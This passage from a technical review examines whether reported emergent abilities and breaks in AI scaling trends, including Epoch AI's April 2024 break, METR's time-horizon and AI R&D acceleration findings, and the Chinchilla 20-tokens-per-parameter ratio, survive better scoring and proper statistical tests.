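In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared exact match with a better-suited continuous score, the loss on each answer's worst token. They chose the worst token because one wrong token makes the whole answer fail. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At some model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups also appeared under the worst-token score, so exact match had not created them. But the share of successful runs tended to grow gradually with model size, so a gap between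 runs is not the same as a threshold in scale.

They also found two groups of runs on MMLU after resetting the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model in 80 different ways and retraining it. The failing runs scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply with a valid option. This difference between models is real and still appears under continuous scoring, but it concerns the format of the answers. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken it for a sudden gain in knowledge.

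*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. A model that starts to write real words will change both of these at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

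### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions don't require a model to get a long string of tokens right, yet they produced many of the jumps on Wei's list. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains why. A model gets credit when the correct option has a higher probability than every wrong one, so its score depends on the wrong options too.

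Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is right. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model is wrong. In practice most of the probability goes to text that isn't among the options at all, so a larger model can make the correct option several times more probable and still lose the point, as in this invented example:

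| | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 40% | right |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.02, 0.02 | 34% | wrong |

This happens because a model learns which answers are plausible as well as which are true. For example, some GPT-3 models gave George Washington as the second president.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they calculated the correlation between each question's score and training computation. When the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When it was the correct option's share of the total probability given to all the options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40%. The percentage was about as low with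 the Brier score and lower with accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The fluctuations in wrong options don't cancel out over many questions either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes nothing if both are far behind the correct one, but it can make the model's answer wrong if one of them is close. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as computation increases, which gives some hope of predicting them, but for a given probability on the correct option, the probabilities on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

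These results weaken the case for using the 2023 paper to argue that performance is predictable. Switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but a curve that looks smooth in hindsight can still be hard to predict.

### What stretching the vertical axis can do

Some rescorings only stretch or squeeze the vertical axis, such as plotting the logarithm of accuracy instead of accuracy. Suppose accuracy jumps from 20% to 70% at some model size, with no values in between. Any continuous, strictly increasing function f turns this into a jump from f(20%) to f(70%), and those two values must differ. This kind of rescaling can bend a curve or shrink a discontinuity, but it can't remove one. It also keeps a continuous curve continuous, so creating a discontinuity takes a scoring rule with a step in it, such as a cutoff.

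Rescaling the y-axis can turn any continuous curve that keeps rising into a straight line, however steep it is, so finding an axis on which progress looks steady doesn't prove that the scoring rule produced the jump. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A researcher therefore needs a reason for choosing an axis that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Loss is a justified choice because pretraining reduces it, and exact match is justified when only a complete answer is useful.

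Rescaling the score with an increasing function also can't turn a fall into a rise, so it can't straighten the curves in Wei's strongest cases, where performance dips before it rises.

Token edit distance measures how far an answer is from the correct one, while exact match only measures whether it is correct. Two models can both score zero on exact match even if one gets a single digit wrong and the other gets four wrong. No transformation of the published exact-match scores can separate these models, so a researcher needs their original answers to compute edit distance.

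### Averages that hide jumps

A score can also hide sudden changes by averaging over them. Suppose a model's loss is an average over 1,000 equally common skills, and the loss on each skill drops suddenly by 1 nat at a different scale. Each drop lowers the average by 0.001 nats, too little to notice on a plot. If the drops are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale axis, the average falls in almost a straight line.

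*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a version of this model in which a few skills are common and many are rare. The model learns the common ones first, and the total loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. Rare skills can then appear abruptly without visibly changing the total loss, so a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that individual abilities arrive smoothly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already raised the possibility of such hidden jumps in a study of how a language model learns grammar.

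Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps in a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the digits of the answers by how the loss on each had changed during training. The groups matched the digits' positions in the sum, but none isolated carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. They then split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in which the model's parameters had moved, and grouped the digits again. This time, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry, and that group's loss along one direction changed at a point where the ordinary loss curve looked smooth.

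The recovery of a recognisable skill is the best part of this evidence. The count of "hidden breakthroughs" is less persuasive, because Kangaslahti and colleagues place each breakthrough at the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, even a smooth one with a little noise. They also tested only small models, the larger of which had 40 million parameters.

Averaging can produce a false plateau too. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, models got worse with scale before they got better. One of these questions is about the direction in which heat doesn't flow, and small models tended to answer as if the "doesn't" weren't there. On the easiest questions, models improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose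 sharply when performance on both groups began to improve.

The definition of difficulty may account for part of the pattern, because it was based on the small models' scores. One of the "easiest" questions asks how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models favoured the first option, "90%", which may reflect a tendency to choose the first option more than any knowledge of the subject. If larger models lack this tendency, their scores on such questions will fall for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Grouping questions by features fixed beforehand, such as the number of carries in a sum, avoids this problem.

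### Which rescorings to run

The following checks need the models' original answers and token probabilities, but no new training. Whoever runs them should choose the alternative scoring rules before seeing any results, and keep the prompts the same in the first three checks so that only the scoring changes.

1. Rescore the same answers with partial credit, such as token edit distance. If the small models improve steadily, exact match produced the flat part of the curve, and the ability was not absent below the threshold. If they stay flat, partial credit may still be too coarse, so the next check is needed either way.

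2. Plot the loss on the correct answer against scale, along with the loss on its worst token. If both fall smoothly, the models' predictions show no sign of a jump. A kink in either one means that exact match is not the whole explanation.

3. Calculate how much of the jump the scoring rule accounts for. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each given the correct tokens before it, gives the exact chance that the model would produce that answer by random sampling. This avoids the assumption that errors are independent. If the average over all questions matches the observed exact-match curve, a smooth loss and a strict rule explain the jump completely. If the observed curve is steeper, the likely suspects are a model that always writes its most probable token, or a marking program that rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

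4. For multiple-choice tests, plot the log-probability of the correct option, then its share among the options, then accuracy. If the jump first appears in accuracy, the cutoff produced it. If it first appears in the share, the models have changed how they treat the wrong options. Then repeat the test with the options written out in full instead of labelled by letter. A jump that vanishes probably came from learning to answer with letters.

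5. Split the questions into groups by features chosen in advance, and plot the loss for each. If the overall score was flat only because two groups moved in opposite directions, the plateau came from the mixture of questions. If one group jumps while the average stays smooth, the average was hiding a possible threshold. Each group is another chance to find a jump by luck, so the correction for multiple tests has to include them all.

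The strongest result these checks can give is a jump in the loss on correct answers that persists within a group of similar questions. This rules out the scoring rule as the sole cause, but a steep continuous curve would pass the same checks. Distinguishing the two requires testing more models near the claimed threshold.

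## Testing for a break with few models and small tests

Most scaling curves come from tests with too few questions to register rare successes, so the flat part of the curve may not really be flat. They also include too few models to show what happens during the rise.

### What a score of zero can hide

A model with a 1% chance of getting each question right will score zero on a 100-question test 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is 0.37. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n questions rules out only accuracies above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% for a 100-question test and 0.15% for the 2,000 additions OpenAI gave GPT-3.

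Suppose five models each use ten times as much computation as the one before, and their true accuracies are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10%. These accuracies follow a power law with no break. On a test of 100 questions, the models' likely numbers of correct answers are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 10, and someone would probably report that an ability appears at the fourth or fifth model.

A test would need about 300,000 questions to have a good chance of seeing the smallest model succeed once. Sampling many answers to the same question is easier. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposes a method called PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering the same question, and a program marks each answer, until r answers have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. For example, a model whose second correct answer comes on attempt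 4,000 has an estimated success rate of 0.05%.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2, which makes the estimate for any one question very rough and biases it upward. When successes are rare and r is 2, r/K averages about twice the true rate. When r is 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, it averages about seven times the true rate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias but requires r to be at least 2.

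When measured with PassUntil, small models improved steadily on tasks where ordinary tests had shown almost no progress. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues could predict its score on a programming test almost exactly. On some tasks, though, performance still rose faster than a power law allows. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they attribute this to specialised circuits inside a model that become active at certain scales. A formula with several circuits has more free parameters than a power law and would fit better even if this explanation were wrong, so the fit alone is weak support. But the faster rise is harder to dismiss than a jump from zero on a small test.

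Repeated sampling also picks up lucky guesses. The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998, so a model that writes a random number in that range will be right about once in 1,800 attempts. A success rate near that level isn't evidence that the model can add. The method requires random sampling, so it doesn't apply to a model that always writes its most probable token.

### Gaps between model sizes

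Better resolution of the scores doesn't help with the gaps between models. Take a smooth S-shaped curve on which accuracy goes from 10% to 90% over a 30-fold increase in computation. Here is what a researcher would measure with models at different spacings:

| Computation between neighbouring models | Accuracy of successive models (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 0, 5, 95, 100 |
| 10 times | 0, 5, 50, 95, 100 |
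| 3.2 times | 0, 1, 5, 18, 50, 82, 95, 99, 100 |

The top row looks like a switch and the bottom row looks like gradual learning, but both come from the same curve.

If training new models is affordable, a jump can be located efficiently by training one in the middle of the gap (on the logarithmic axis), seeing which neighbour's score it is closer to, and repeating in the half that still contains the rise. Four rounds would narrow the 66-fold gap in scale between Chinchilla models with reported MMLU scores to a factor of 1.3. If the midpoint model scores halfway between its neighbours, the rise is probably gradual, and evenly spaced models are more useful than further halving.

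### Comparing a power law, a sigmoid and a broken power law

Once there are enough models to fit a curve, the next step is to choose which kind to use. In the table, C is training computation and y is a measure that falls as models improve, such as loss or the negative logarithm of accuracy.

| Curve | Formula | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = A × C^(−α) | 2 |
| Sigmoid | accuracy = 1 / (1 + (C₀/C)^k) | 2, or 4 if the floor and ceiling are unknown |
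| Broken power law | y = A × C^(−α) up to C*, then a new exponent β, with the two parts meeting at C* | 4 |

Only the broken power law contains a threshold. Nothing special happens at a sigmoid's midpoint, C₀, though people often mistakenly call it a threshold.

The broken power law always fits at least as well as the plain one, because setting β equal to α turns it into the plain one. The usual remedy is to penalize each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter to a measure of misfit, and the curve with the lower total is preferred. With eight models, the broken power law has the lower AIC if it cuts the squared error by about 40%, which is far too easy. A standard correction for small samples, AICc, raises the requirement to about 97%, because four parameters and an error estimate leave so few spare data points that almost any fit will look good.

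Predicting the results of held-out models is a more direct test. A researcher could fit each curve to the five smallest models and predict the sixth, then fit the six smallest and predict the seventh, and so on. The researcher would then choose the curve with the smallest prediction errors. Extra parameters that only fitted noise will make the predictions worse. In Krajewski and colleagues' experiments, the formula with a break predicted slightly worse on average than the simple one.

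Fitting a curve to small models cannot reveal a break that lies beyond them. If a power law fitted to small models badly underestimates the large ones, either there is a break or a power law was the wrong smooth curve. The researcher should check whether a sigmoid fitted to the same small models does better. At least three models should also lie above the claimed break, because two determine the new slope and a third is needed to test it. In GPT-3's addition scores, only one model is well up the slope, so a broken power law can pass through it exactly, whatever its score.

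### When the data choose the break

On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and a broken power law is a line with a bend. If someone names the location of the bend beforehand, the standard test compares the squared error of the straight line, RSS₀, with that of the bent one, RSS₁:

F = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / (RSS₁ / (n − 3))

where n is the number of models. A large F means that the bend removed more error than chance usually would.

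In practice, people look at the plot and put the bend where it fits best. The F they then calculate is the largest of many, so the look-elsewhere effect applies. The statistician Robert Davies identified a deeper problem in 1977. If there is no bend, the estimate of its location has no true value to converge to, as an ordinary parameter's estimate would, and the standard theory fails. Davies derived an upper bound on the true p-value. Donald Andrews published critical values for the largest F in 1993 and corrected them in 2003.

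Andrews's values assume a large sample and a horizontal variable that doesn't trend steadily upwards, so they don't strictly apply to scaling curves. For a line that bends without jumping, a small-sample relative of Davies's bound gives

p ≤ p₀ + (L/π) × (1 − S)^((n − 4)/2)

Here p₀ is the ordinary p-value at the best location, and S is the share of the straight line's squared error that the bend removes. L measures how much the bent line's shape changes as the bend moves across the range searched. L is about 2.5 for eight evenly spaced models and about 3.6 for 17 if we ignore the ends. The table shows how large F has to be.

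| Change tested | Models | 5% level, location named beforehand | 5% level, location searched for | 1% level, named | 1% level, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, searching the middle 70% (Andrews) | many | 3.8 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Bend in a line | 17 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16 |
| Bend in a line | 8 | 6.6 | 17 | 16 | 43 |

With eight models and a bend location chosen from the data, adding the bend must reduce the straight line's squared error by more than three-quarters to be significant at the 5% level. Using the F-test cutoff of 6.6, which assumes the location was fixed in advance, could produce a false positive up to 20% of the time.

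### A simulation for eight models

The formula assumes a straight line and errors of equal size, but benchmark scores often have neither. Simulating the whole search, as ATLAS did, can handle both:

1. Fit the best smooth curve without a break to the eight real scores.
2. Generate eight artificial scores from that curve, at the same model sizes. Add the variation that comes from the limited number of questions and the variation between training runs.
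3. Fit the smooth curve and the broken one to the artificial scores, searching for the break exactly as in the real analysis, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.
5. Repeat the whole exercise with a sigmoid as the smooth curve if step 1 used a power law, and report the larger p-value.
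6. Generate data that do have a break of the claimed size, and count how often the test finds it.

The last step matters because a test with eight models may miss most real breaks. If it finds a break of the claimed size only a fifth of the time, a negative result is weak evidence that the break doesn't exist.

Variation between training runs needs the most care, because researchers can't estimate it from a single run per model size. A researcher who ignores it can mistake an unusually good run for a bend in the scaling curve.

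### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

The same methods apply when the horizontal axis is time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for a break in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. To build the index, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The steepness of the curve varies by benchmark. Capability and difficulty are estimated together.

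Epoch AI had data on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept only the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend in the line through those points, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the range. The date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

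To measure uncertainty, Epoch AI drew new data sets at random from the original models, with repeats allowed, and refitted the line each time. The 90% intervals were wide:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

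The bent line had the lower AIC by 5.2 points, which Epoch AI converts into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. BIC, a stricter criterion, gave a Bayes factor of 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

These figures somewhat overstate the evidence for a break. With the small-sample correction, the evidence ratio falls from 13.5 to about 2. The published AIC values imply that adding the bend reduced the straight line's squared error by about 42%, which gives an F statistic of about 10. If someone had named April 2024 as the break date in advance, the p-value would be about 0.7%. Allowing for the search over possible dates raises it to about 4%, assuming evenly spaced models and independent errors. The errors are probably not independent, since successive record-holders often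 come from the same laboratory and are scored on the same tests.

The estimated date of the break is also earlier than Epoch AI's explanation would suggest. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that produced them. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the break. The estimate is probably early because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet. If the record jumped in September, a fitted line that can't jump has to start climbing earlier to reach the new level in time.

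### Eight curves instead of two

Epoch AI acknowledged that it had compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with smooth exponential growth. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added that comparison, fitting eight curves to four measures of capability. Five of the curves accelerate smoothly, including an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The other three are a straight line, a line that may bend once, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and for other models, which allows a jump as well as a new slope.

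Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the early models and predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fit and predicted again, until no models were left. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared each data set in four ways. One version used only the main numbered releases of three companies, in case frequent minor releases made progress look faster. To test how robust the result was, it dropped observations one at a time and checked whether a different curve then predicted best.

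Three of the four measures accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The pair of separate lines did best across these three measures, with a jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep.

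This therefore strengthens the case for acceleration beyond the 17-point fit, but not the case for a break. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the winning curve. The winning curve also had an advantage because Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the others when reasoning models were already known to have done well, which someone forecasting in early 2024 couldn't have done.

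The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a break could easily have missed one.

### Could the measurements have caused the bend?

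The ECI and the time horizon both bend in 2024, and Epoch AI's fit to the time horizon found a 40% acceleration in October of that year. These bends may not independently confirm a break, because both measures join easier tests to harder ones, and the models of 2024 were moving from the range covered by the easier tests to the range covered by the harder ones.

Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's task suite consists of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. A long task is a chain of short steps that all have to succeed, just as every token of a long answer has to be correct under exact match. Progress at a constant rate would therefore appear to speed up once models had finished the short tasks and started on the long ones. METR's formula fits a single steepness to the whole suite, so it can't account for this difference between short and long tasks.

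The ECI estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, so harder or steeper tests alone need not distort it. But many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the skills reasoning models are best at. If the tests shift towards those skills, a model that improves mainly in them will seem to have improved more overall than it has. If two curves both bend because people started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, the two bends count as one piece of evidence.

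WeirdML shows no bend, but this fits both explanations. Because it is a single test, it should show no bend if the joins between benchmarks are responsible. It should also show none if Epoch AI is right that training neglected such tasks. The best check would be to give every model since 2022 one fixed set of tasks with the same mix of skills at every difficulty. Refitting the ECI with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024 would take less work, although the best models now get nearly everything right on many of them.

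The checks on the time horizon so far have mostly examined other weaknesses. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the estimates of how long people take on the tasks, which METR had treated as exact. Including the uncertainty in these estimates widened the intervals for individual models by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with difficulty would affect it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

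### METR's break in October 2025

In November 2026 a second break attracted more attention. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal Anthropic data, including the AECI, an internal version of the ECI that also scores models Anthropic had not released. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports the main result that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a longer baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025. A different baseline can change the ratio, so anyone who quotes the doubling should say which baseline they used.

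*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guesses AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, if AI plausibly caused it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, but METR's range includes values well below it as well as above it.

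Public models alone would also fit a single jump in Anthropic's progress, with its larger Mythos models, followed by a return to the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, and that including the latest of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one. Fitting a bend without a jump would attribute some of the jump to the slope, and the same method seems to have moved Epoch AI's break to an earlier date.

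The internal models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that each is a different version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. Their scores differ from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. Data points that close together mostly repeat each other, and a test that treats them as independent will give too small a p-value.

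nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that began that year and continued after METR's report, looked at each laboratory separately. On the ordinary ECI, OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, each laboratory had one acceleration, and Anthropic's may be the same shift to reasoning models arriving a year later, rather than the effect of AI doing research.

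Separating the laboratories also helps avoid mistaking a change of leader for an acceleration. The industry record is the highest score any laboratory has reached, so if each laboratory improves in a straight line, the record can bend only upwards. Suppose one laboratory gains 8 points a year and another starts lower but gains 15. When the second overtakes the first, the record's growth jumps from 8 to 15 points a year, even though neither laboratory has sped up.

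METR had evidence about causes that others can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in order to avoid helping competitors. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public data make an acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't show whether it was a bend, a jump or both, and they are weak evidence about its cause. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so results from later models may not settle these questions quickly.

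### A date is not a scale

Neither break is a threshold in scale. Computation, data, training methods and the tests themselves all change from one year's models to the next, and any of them could contribute to a break at a particular date. Suppose capability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computation. If developers go from multiplying computation by 4 each year to multiplying it by 16, capability will rise twice as fast from that date on, even though there is no threshold. A real threshold in scale could also be invisible in a plot against time if laboratories reached it in different years.

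Epoch AI's data show that a later model can have a longer time horizon despite using less training computation. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and has a time horizon of about 5 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about a fifth of the computation and has a time horizon of about 27 minutes. DeepSeek-R1 therefore did not reach its longer time horizon by passing a critical amount of training computation that GPT-4 had fallen short of. To show that a break over time reflects scale, a researcher would have to plot models from a single family against training computation and find the break again.

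## Testing a claimed critical ratio or constant

A ratio that really is constant should be the same in small and large models, so researchers can test it without reaching any particular scale. Three such ratios are well known. The first is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which DeepMind found to be the best use of a training budget. The second is the number of bits a model can store per parameter, which one study put at about 2 and another at about 3.6. The third is the share of the training data that a source must make up before a model learns much from it.

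A ratio's closeness to a round number is very weak evidence that the number is special. By Good's rule, a ratio known to within 30% has about half a correct digit, so a round number that exactly matches the estimate gets a factor of about five in its favour. Allowing for the other round numbers that could have matched removes nearly all of that factor. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the range from 10 to 100 lies within 30% of 10, 20, 50 or 100, so most ratios in that range would have matched one of them.

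It matters much more whether the number stays put. These are the checks, in the order in which to make them:

1. Units: what exactly does the number count, and would a different tokenizer or a different way of counting parameters change it?
2. Uncertainty: how wide is an honest interval, and do different methods of estimation agree within it?
3. Stability: does the number move by more than its uncertainty when the data, the model size or the training recipe changes?
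4. A reason for constancy: what would hold the number fixed, and what else should be true if that reason is right?

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so at a fixed budget, doubling one halves the other. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways:

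1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each amount of computation.
2. They fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses and calculated the best division from it.

The formula in the third method is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

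where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In all three methods, the best model size grows as computation to some power a, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power 1 − a. The ratio between them is therefore constant only if a is exactly 0.5.

The first two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49, and the third gave 0.46. Although these values are close, the first method gives an optimal size of 67 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, and the third gives 40 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the third fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20.

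Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a figure, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. They got 0.513 for a and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper made the formula fit even worse.

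The same mistake produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the third method's exponent, but the corrected 80% interval is about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they probably had fewer than 500. When they resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the program barely moved from its starting point each time, so it returned nearly the same answer. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and got an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the finished fit. A careful reader could have noticed the problem in 2022, because the three methods'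 estimates differed by up to 40 times the width of the published interval.

The corrected interval is compatible with a constant ratio but doesn't establish one. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, the best ratio could change by anywhere from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 15%. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that at high compute budgets the best model size grew more slowly than their power law predicted, which would make the ratio rise.

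Differences in how parameters are counted can have little effect on the best ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts listed for 50 of the models all disagreed with a standard formula, by up to 15%. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but keeps it level across budgets. Adding the same amount to every count is a bigger problem because it changes small models' counts proportionally more, which makes the ratio rise or fall with budget. This can happen when one researcher counts the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token) and another leaves them out. It partly explains why a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended a ratio that falls threefold with each tenfold increase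 in budget. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer. If a different tokenizer cuts the same text into 20% more tokens, a training run with 20 tokens per parameter becomes one with 24.

The ratio is much less stable when the data or the type of model changes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio between 10 and 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of web text, with no clear trend as the budget grew. For diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens at one budget, a ratio of 80. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Accuracy on reasoning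 tasks peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, but performance on memorization tasks kept improving as the ratio fell.

The largest drift comes from models trained on chemical data. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that the best model size grew from 2.5 million parameters at the smallest budget to 700 million at the largest, so the best ratio fell from about 80 to about 3. The researchers still trained all their models at 20 to 1, because that ratio kept the loss within 1% of the best achievable across the whole range of budgets.

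They could do so because the optimum is very flat. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who trains at twice the best ratio needs only about 4% more computation to reach the same loss. Training at ten times the best ratio takes about 60% more, but the model is less than half the size, so it is cheaper to run. Developers often accept the extra computation. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) checked 257 released models and found a median of 6,800 tokens per parameter among those with fewer than a billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion (leaving out mixture-of-experts models). If training broke down soon after 20 tokens per parameter, developers would have noticed by now.

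The formula gives a constant ratio only if α and β are equal. The corrected estimates are 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, so they may well be equal. But Hoffmann and colleagues measured these exponents and did not derive them, so the fit doesn't explain why they would be equal. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) treats 1/20 as a fixed constant in its theory because the exponents agree within statistical error. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also uses 20 to 1, but warns that the figure came from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and data mixture. That caution is right, because 20 is a good first guess for an ordinary language model but not a threshold.

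### Two bits or 3.6

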